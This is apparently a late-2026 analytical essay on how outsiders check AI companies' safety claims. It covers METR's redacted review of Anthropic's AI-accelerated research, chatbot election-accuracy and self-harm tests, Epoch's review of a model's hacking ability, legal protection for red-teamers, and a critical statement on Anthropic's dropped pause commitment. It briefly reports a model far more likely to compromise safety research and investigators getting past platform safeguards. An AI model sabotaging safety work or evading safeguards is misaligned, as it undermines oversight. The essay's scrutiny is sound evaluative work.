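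METR's figure of 1.9 does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold. METR measured the acceleration against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic had a faster period before AI began to help, reaching the threshold would take a faster pace than METR's comparison implies. But the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could reach the threshold before its measured pace had doubled.

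### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information. The findings did depend on it, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

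METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists three kinds of missing material: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this material was difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

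The reason is plausible. A detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would be very valuable to its competitors, and helping them accelerate could increase the danger the assessment was meant to measure. But the same reason could justify withholding almost everything an outsider would need to check a claim about research speed. Secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, so readers cannot easily tell how much of it is for safety. METR reported the reason without endorsing it, which is less supportive than its 2025 finding that the redactions were justified on balance.

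Readers can still examine the index themselves, as dprkay did, and decide whether 1.9 is a fair summary. However, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, as Cotra notes, so readers cannot evaluate that claim. They also have to trust METR's finding that there are no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which matters most for forecasts and is among the hardest to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) considers this finding significant.

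METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore need to trust that METR reported the evidence honestly and that it interpreted ambiguous evidence well, and the second is a lot to ask. Publishing the missing pages would have let other experts join the argument about 80%, though it might not have ended it.

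### How much assurance the reviews provide

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such work. At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems over a limited period. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

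METR's first four reviews rank at or near the bottom of this scale. They covered particular reports over limited periods and relied mainly on what Anthropic chose to share. The October 2026 review is the weakest of the four in this respect, however good its reasoning, because it was based on a single document.

The November assessment probably belongs between the first two levels. METR looked beyond individual models to how the whole company does research, and it could compare documents with data and with what staff said. But Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse requests, and the access ended after 11 weeks. METR therefore had some protection against honest mistakes, such as the miscounted survey response in February's report, but much less against a company that wanted to mislead it. Nothing in the assessment suggests that Anthropic wanted to, and a company trying to hide its acceleration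 would be very unlikely to have provided the evidence for a doubling.

### What followed

In a securities filing earlier that week, ahead of its share offering, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

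METR's work may have influenced this, but the dates don't establish that it did. Anthropic had to read the assessment before publication to redact it, so even the earlier filing could reflect METR's findings. The company was also collecting its own evidence and had legal reasons to be careful about what it told investors. By relying on expectations, Anthropic avoided conceding METR's more awkward point, that its models might have crossed the threshold by July. Cotra thought the observed acceleration was already enough to cross it.

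The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also revised its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. All of the update's authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the connection is fairly direct in this case.

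Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly and was surprised that others had not foreseen the acceleration. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has modelled the question in detail, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some well-informed people had discounted Anthropic's statements, but when METR, which had no shares to sell, reported a similar number, they gave it more weight.

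A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the unredacted report. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supported the idea.

### Access that a company can withdraw

METR does not depend on Anthropic for money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. But it depends on developers for access, and it acknowledges that several have also let it use their models for free. In the November assessment, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosing this pressure helps readers but doesn't remove it. METR could test a released model without Anthropic's consent, but it could not have learned an unreleased model's capabilities that way.

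METR's record suggests that the pressure has not silenced it. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and Anthropic gave it far more access three months later. In November, METR disclosed that most of the key evidence was missing. A reviewer anxious to please would probably have kept quiet about both problems. It is harder to know how METR's requests or choice of subjects might have differed if it had a legal right to the data.

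Through its access, METR learned that the acceleration continued in models Anthropic had not released, and that the company was privately less sure about its threshold than it had told the public. No outsider could have established either without that access. The public learned of these findings only when METR's review came out, 16 weeks after 15 July, the date the August report covered. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would once have made in more than seven months.

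Anthropic could have arranged an earlier review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's commitment to its mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted at the time that it had not done so. A parliamentary committee or regulator with its own right to the evidence would depend less on anyone's goodwill. Anthropic says it made the redactions because rival developers could use the information, but that is a weak reason to withhold it from a public body that can keep it confidential.

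## Outside tests of released models

METR needed Anthropic's permission to study models the company had not released. But anyone can test a released chatbot, and the company has no right to redact what they publish. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders tested chatbots to check companies' claims about election information, hacking and self-harm. They found real problems, but in each case they may not have tested the same thing the company had made claims about.

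### Voting questions for seven chatbots

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company prepared its Claude models for the US midterms. In one test, Anthropic mixed 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, and the two models tested responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. In another, it asked more than 600 questions about the midterms, and the models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". Neither test measured whether the answers were right, and a model can search the web and still give the wrong election deadline.

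The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) hired Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to test how accurately ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products answered questions about 63 close races. The researchers used the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions as their questions, so the test resembled what voters type. They had collected 151,872 answers by 20 October, and assessed accuracy on a sample from that month. Gardner (2026) announced the results eight days before the election in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

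| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Voting-logistics answers that were wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Voting-logistics answers that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| Claude's wrong or outdated answers on voting | One in three |
| Copilot's | One in four |
| ChatGPT's | One in ten |
| Answers to all questions with at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

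The products' error rates varied widely around the 13.9% average. If every product answered the same number of voting questions, the seven error rates must add up to about 97 points. Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT account for about 68 of those, so the other four would average roughly 7%.

Gardner's announcement does not give the size of the October sample, which matters most for the figures on individual chatbots. With 100 voting answers from each, Claude's true error rate would probably lie between 24% and 43%, and ChatGPT's between 5% and 18%. With only 30 answers each, the ranges would overlap, at about 17% to 53% and 2% to 27%. The real uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges suggest, because one bad web page can cause errors in many answers about the same state. IFPG promised to publish its full methodology in a final report after the election.

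The project's questions about attacks on candidates also had a partisan slant, since they covered only attacks on Democrats. That is a reason to be careful with its findings about political content, but it has no obvious effect on its findings about factual matters such as registration deadlines.

### Whether the developer interface made Claude look worse

McQue reported the findings for NPR the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses internally and found them comparable. Both replies appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong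 Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Anthropic's point is fair in principle. On Claude.ai, its consumer site, the company adds its own instructions to every conversation. It also shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide, when someone asks about registration or polling places. Developers who use the API get neither by default.

The banner could protect voters without making Claude more accurate, because someone who read the wrong deadline would have a link to the right one beside it. So a missing banner would make IFPG's test a poor measure of harm to voters, but it wouldn't explain why Claude got the deadline wrong. The extra instructions might have changed the answers themselves, and web search might have too, if IFPG tested without it.

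IFPG probably had search on, at least for much of the test. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found that 147 of Claude's answers quoted polls from Wedgewood, a firm that first appeared in June 2026 and later admitted to fabricating its data. Claude could hardly have known about those polls without searching the web. (Copilot repeated them 298 times and ChatGPT 258 times, so Claude did not come out worst on every kind of error.)

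IFPG's answer is also weaker than it sounds because it used the word "comparable" without giving a number. If Claude's true error rates were 33% through the API and 20% on the web, a comparison of 50 answers from each interface would often fail to detect the difference. IFPG could have settled the matter by publishing both error rates for the same questions, asked on the same days.

Anthropic could have settled even more easily whether the API results apply to Claude.ai. It knows which safeguards run on which interface, so it could have said whether any were inactive instead of saying that some "may" have been. It could also have put the same autocomplete questions to Claude.ai and published the error rate. Until one side publishes such figures, it is reasonable to conclude that Claude made many errors through the API and that its error rate on Claude.ai is uncertain.

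Other tests make it likely that the consumer products had the problem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, also asked chatbots about voting. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, though more than half of those were only incomplete. ISD considered 12% of answers potentially misleading, about twice IFPG's 5.9%, but it seems to have counted every inaccurate or outdated answer, while IFPG looked for errors that could cause someone to lose their vote.

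In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post with addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district in 48% of more than 3,000 voter guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

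The products were changing while the outsiders tested them. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would start giving state-specific answers about polling places and identification later that month. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that official voting data was live in ChatGPT. IFPG's figures may therefore describe slightly worse products than people used on Election Day.

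After the findings came out, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic said it had updated Claude's instructions on requests for voting advice, but this concerned a separate NPR test in which chatbots suggested candidates. OpenAI mainly complained that the experiment did not represent normal use, but this too seems to have been about the NPR test.

The stakes rose in the last weeks before the election, as more of Claude's conversations turned to voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put elections and voting at 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week of the early autumn. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at more than 5% on Election Day and concluded that the company's safeguards "pointed people to reliable sources". That may be true, but it doesn't answer IFPG's complaint, which was about what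 Claude itself told people.

### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability

A counter-report can also support the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of what it called "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results that companies, government testers and academics had already published. Epoch ran no hacking tests of its own.

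Epoch separated Anthropic's claim into one about finding software flaws and one about exploiting them. An attacker needs to notice, for instance, that a program handles memory carelessly, and then work out how to use that mistake to crash the program or take control of it.

To measure exploitation, Epoch pooled about fifteen benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind the capability index in METR's November assessment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the trend comparison alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was better, but newer and harder benchmarks also showed large gaps between the two models.

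The review explains why informed people had disagreed. Some early comparisons used an older internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Several popular benchmarks were also too close to saturated to show the difference.

Epoch had to make some awkward judgements, and it lists them in an appendix. One benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws and gives credit only if the model gains full control of the program. Its creators estimated that this was possible for only 60% to 70% of them. Epoch therefore treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score:

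adjusted score = successes ÷ (0.65 × 898)

A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 50%, up from 33% without the adjustment. Epoch says any cap of 50% or more would leave its results much the same. Readers can check this by redoing the calculation, which is harder with most company benchmarks.

Some of the numbers still came from Anthropic, including a perfect score on its own benchmark of flawed financial programs, but the finding is also supported by the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

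Finding flaws was harder to assess, because no unsaturated benchmark measured it. Epoch looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It looks like strong evidence for Anthropic, but the number of flaws found depends on effort as well as ability:

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

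A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. Either a model 3.6 times as good at searching or an old model with 3.6 times the budget would produce that rise. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits, so the budget had grown. The partners praised the model, but Epoch cautions that organisations receiving free credits are not neutral.

The best counterexample was curl, a widely used program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model was probably better because it raised fewer false alarms and recognised which flaws were serious. The curl result fits poorly with the claim about fewer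 false alarms, although five reports are too few to settle it.

Epoch supported the part of the claim that best justified restricting the model, which was the sudden improvement in exploitation. Such an improvement gives defenders less time to fix known flaws, even if models have not become better at finding new ones. Anthropic had little to rebut in the review, and sceptics could draw a more precise objection from it than "hype". The review is easier to trust than one that finds fault with everything, because Epoch clearly had not decided its conclusion in advance.

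### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on self-harm

OpenAI presented GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025, as an advance in safety. One change was "safe completion", in which the model tries to give as much help as it safely can. Earlier models mostly either answered a risky question or refused it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, argued that this change made the model less safe. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o.

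GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, or 53% and 43%, according to the Guardian's *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful answers than previously, tests find* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises this as "significantly more" harmful responses, and Landymore began *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* with "It's official". A difference of 11 answers is weak support for either description. If the two sets of answers were separate random samples, the difference could plausibly be anything from 3 percentage points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it.

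Using the same prompts for both models strengthens the comparison, but how much depends on how often the models differed. If only 11 prompts drew a harmful answer from just one model, and that model was GPT-5 every time, chance would produce such a lopsided result about once in 1,000 tries. If there were 41 such prompts, with GPT-5 giving the harmful answer to 26 and GPT-4o to 15, chance would produce a gap that large about once in eight tries. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, but they make it hard to believe that GPT-5 was much safer than GPT-4o on these prompts.

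A safe completion is meant to contain some information on a sensitive subject, so a grader who counts any such information as harmful will mark the method down for doing what it was designed to do. That can be unfair when the answer gives general facts about a drug, which may keep someone safe, but it is fair when the answer gives a plan for hiding an eating disorder from relatives.

Quinn's 99% figure is how often GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) has reason to worry about a product that keeps vulnerable people talking. But the figure needs more care than its headline suggests, because an invitation to continue isn't necessarily harmful. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* reproduces an answer in which ChatGPT set out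 a dangerously restrictive diet, warned against following it, and then offered to write a safer one. The diet was harmful, but the offer was arguably the best part of the answer.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect changes it had made to ChatGPT in early October. These included a new version of GPT-5 that was better at recognising distress, automatic switching to safer models, and parental controls. As with Claude's election banner, some of these protections are part of the product, not the model. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute that the tested version had given the 63 answers. It also did not publish a score for the updated version on the same prompts, though running that test would have taken little effort.

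CCDH published on 14 October, so it can't take credit for changes OpenAI had already made. It called on European regulators to act under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. It also reported 20 pieces of harmful content to OpenAI and says the company didn't respond to 19 of the reports.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Checking a company's own figures is harder than inventing a new test. The Norwegian research institute Simula examined the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for two successors to Mythos Preview. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. This table lists its four reasons beside examples from Epoch's appendix and notes. Some of the examples concern other testers.

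| Obstacle | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Internal testing frameworks | OpenAI's 15 private simulated networks for testing attacks |
| Proprietary evaluation methods | Anthropic's closed-source test of finding and exploiting flaws, on which Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time |
| Large computing budgets | UK government tests that processed 100 million tokens in a run |
| Configurations that the public cannot use | The early internal version of Mythos Preview |

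Some replications are too expensive for small nonprofits. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, one run of 100 million tokens costs $1,000, and ten runs on each of five models cost $50,000. The Midas Project had only about that much in late 2024, including pending grants. Asking a chatbot a question about voting costs almost nothing by comparison, which helps explain why small nonprofits test chatbots' answers more often than their hacking skills.

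Simula found similar problems in system cards from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with telling readers more than those companies did about contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the questions in a test. But it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some of those details, and for adding, without explicitly telling users, a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks.

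Such a safeguard may well prevent misuse, but it can distort an outside test. A researcher who gets a lower score than Anthropic did can't tell whether the company exaggerated, the safeguard intervened or the two tests differed in some small way. A low score on a dangerous skill may also reassure people about a model even though anyone who gets the unprotected version can still use its full ability. Anthropic could solve much of both problems by labelling affected answers, or by telling approved testers when the safeguard is on.

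Outside critics can sometimes find problems by reading the card closely, without repeating any tests. Simula pointed out that the card for Mythos 5 reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula thought Anthropic had put this and other declines under a reassuring headline without drawing attention to them.

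Outside testers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their tests. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. In response, the company shut both models down worldwide, which would have halted any outside experiment in progress.

Model updates are a more common problem. A company can nearly always reply that critics tested an old version, and it is often right. Critics can reduce this problem by recording the exact model, date and interface, publishing their prompts, and repeating the test after the company announces an improvement. But if they publish every prompt, the company can train its model to pass the test, so it makes sense to keep some private.

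### Terms of service and legal protection

Companies' terms of use can lead testers to use methods that the companies later criticise. Anthropic's consumer terms have barred automated access to Claude except through an API key or with explicit permission, and OpenAI's have barred automated extraction of ChatGPT's answers. A nonprofit that needs thousands of answers then has to use the API, type the questions by hand or risk breaking the terms. Anthropic objected to IFPG's use of the API, even though its own terms leave that route open for large tests.

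A company can also close a critic's account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that it reproduced scenes from films. He opened another account and reported more results, and Midjourney banned that one too. Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech, alleging in part that the group broke the site's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Government testers have less to fear. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got past safeguards on four major AI platforms.

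The best-known proposal for protecting independent testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. It asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts. To stop people who want to misuse a model from posing as researchers, it suggests that an independent body approve testers in advance, or that companies offer a proper appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

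The second promise probably matters more in practice. A researcher who wins a lawsuit two years later has still lost the chance to test the model while people were using it. That promise is also harder for companies to make, because their automated systems often cannot tell a researcher's dangerous question from anyone else's.

US law only partly protects outside testers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it was written for security flaws, so it may not cover a test for biased or harmful answers. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It thought the research was important, but found that the main obstacles, such as account bans and terms of service, didn't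 come from that ban, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. SB 53's protections against retaliation cover a developer's employees, not outsiders with ordinary accounts.

Private rules have changed a little faster. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that choose to adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

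Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account. However, the promise is part of a scheme in which companies give selected evaluators free access to study the most severe risks. It would probably not protect a nonprofit that bought an ordinary subscription to test a model's answers about voting deadlines.

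## The statement calling Anthropic unsafe before its share offering

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released a three-sentence statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement contains no tests or grades, so its credibility depends on its signers' reputations and on a few facts about Anthropic's conduct. The best documented is that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did, and dropped that commitment in February.

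### The charges

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company courts investors, employees and the public with "safety branding", though the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It ends by asking readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

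The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave its reasons in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), CAIS argues that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's own filings support much of the first charge. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Eight days before the statement, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for research accelerated by AI. It is harder to show from a filing that the company is racing, because Anthropic would describe the same conduct as keeping a careful developer at the front.

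A draft federal bill that leaked in October is relevant to the lobbying charge. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz quotes this explanation and finds it inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. That objection is serious, but the draft doesn't establish a selfish motive, since most companies propose rules they can accept and Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53.

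### What a thousand signatures are worth

The statement's web page lists about 90 signers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS. The signers include both Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

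That breadth makes the statement newsworthy but the signatures harder to interpret. Verdon probably objects to one company gaining power or shaping regulation, not to how quickly Anthropic is building. A safety researcher might want much stricter regulation and have signed because of the dropped commitment. Because the statement makes several charges, we can't assume that all thousand signatories endorse each one.

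The signers also vary in how much they know about Anthropic. They include many specialists in AI safety, but also novelists, about a dozen mathematicians and a former prime minister of Nepal. No signer lists Anthropic as a current or former employer. Some have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Others, including Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, several leaders of PauseAI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, had already published their criticisms, and their signatures add no evidence to that earlier work.

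The total number of signatures is even less informative, because anyone can sign by entering a name and confirming an email address, and nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half of them thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Researchers who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, but readers at least know which group the survey was meant to measure. No comparable survey supports the verdict on Anthropic.

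CAIS made better use of signatures in 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement made only one claim, and the executives who signed it were admitting something awkward about their own products. A signature from Anthropic's staff or board would have had similar value in 2026.

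### The promise to pause

Responsible scaling policies began as an attempt to say in advance when a company should stop. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presents these policies as a first step and predicts that voluntary commitments will not be enough.

The table compares that commitment, as Futurism and Holden Karnofsky describe it, with the text Anthropic adopted on 24 February 2026.

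| Question | Policy from 2023 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens if safeguards fall short? | Anthropic stops training and does not deploy the model | Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do |
| What if rivals carry on? | Anthropic may revise its commitments | A lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe" |
| Which measures does Anthropic plan to take alone? | Those in the policy, unless it revises them | Those it expects to achieve whatever others do, with more ambitious ones as recommendations for the industry |

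Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

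This argument is coherent. If a pause would remove a risk *a* from Anthropic's own models but add a risk *b* by leaving the lead to less careful companies, it makes the world safer only if *a* is greater than *b*. But the old commitment applied when Anthropic could not make its own model safe enough, which is when *a* would be largest. Nobody has a good estimate of *a* or *b*, and Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to believe that *b* is larger. The company also wrote that the situation covered by the commitment "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before it had to test the argument.

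Karnofsky objected that the old rules created pressure to play down what models could do. He also pointed out in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. An essay from before the change, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, supports him on this point. It argues that the policy did not strictly require a pause, but also that Anthropic had presented the policy misleadingly.

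Anthropic had kept the formal right to change its mind, but many people had understood the commitment as firmer than that. In a reply to Karnofsky on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an "explicit commitment" that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter exempted Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent. Another disagreed, noting that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but Karnofsky conceded that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. Sarah Myers West got roughly that impression, describing the policy in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as a pledge to stop building if the technology outran Anthropic's ability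 to control it.

Other critics thought the policy was never worth much. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* reproduces a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called it empty. A reader there asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, objected that Anthropic had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected present harms. If either of them is right, the February change removed little protection, and the charge that Anthropic "weakened" its pledges matters less than the signers suggest.

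GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, takes a more favourable view. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. It also values the new policy's risk reports and safety roadmap, though both still rely largely on self-reporting. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute have since criticised several leading developers for weakening their pledges, though that doesn't show any of them were copying Anthropic.

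Anthropic announced the February change, Kaplan gave an interview and Karnofsky published a long defence, so the signers' word "quietly" does not fit. It better fits Anthropic's removal of its insider-threat commitments in May 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that year was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

Not every part of the policy got weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on how the company selects external reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews cover. These procedures can reveal a danger, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop if one is found.

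### Three meanings of "safe"

Anthropic's documents prove that the commitment changed and include the company's reasons. They can't establish whether Anthropic is a safe company, partly because people use "safe" to mean different things.

The Future of Life Institute's July index ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a grade of C+. The institute's founder and David Krueger, one of the index's regular reviewers, later signed the statement, which is consistent with that grade. Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Judging whether a company is doing enough requires a view on how hard it is to control advanced AI, which no company policy can supply.

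A third meaning is how much danger the company adds to the world. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This is compatible with Anthropic being more careful than its competitors:

danger added = chance of building superintelligence first × chance of disaster if it does

In an invented example, a careful leader has a 40% chance of getting there first and a 5% chance of causing disaster if it does, which adds 2 percentage points of risk. A careless laggard with a 10% chance of getting there first and a 15% chance of disaster adds 1.5. The leader adds more risk overall, even though it is a third as likely to cause disaster if it gets there first. The formula also leaves out how each company affects the others' speed, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

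Soares focuses on that effect in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others, but he argues that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. His argument is better than the statement's because he grants Anthropic's main premise and still faults the company's conduct.

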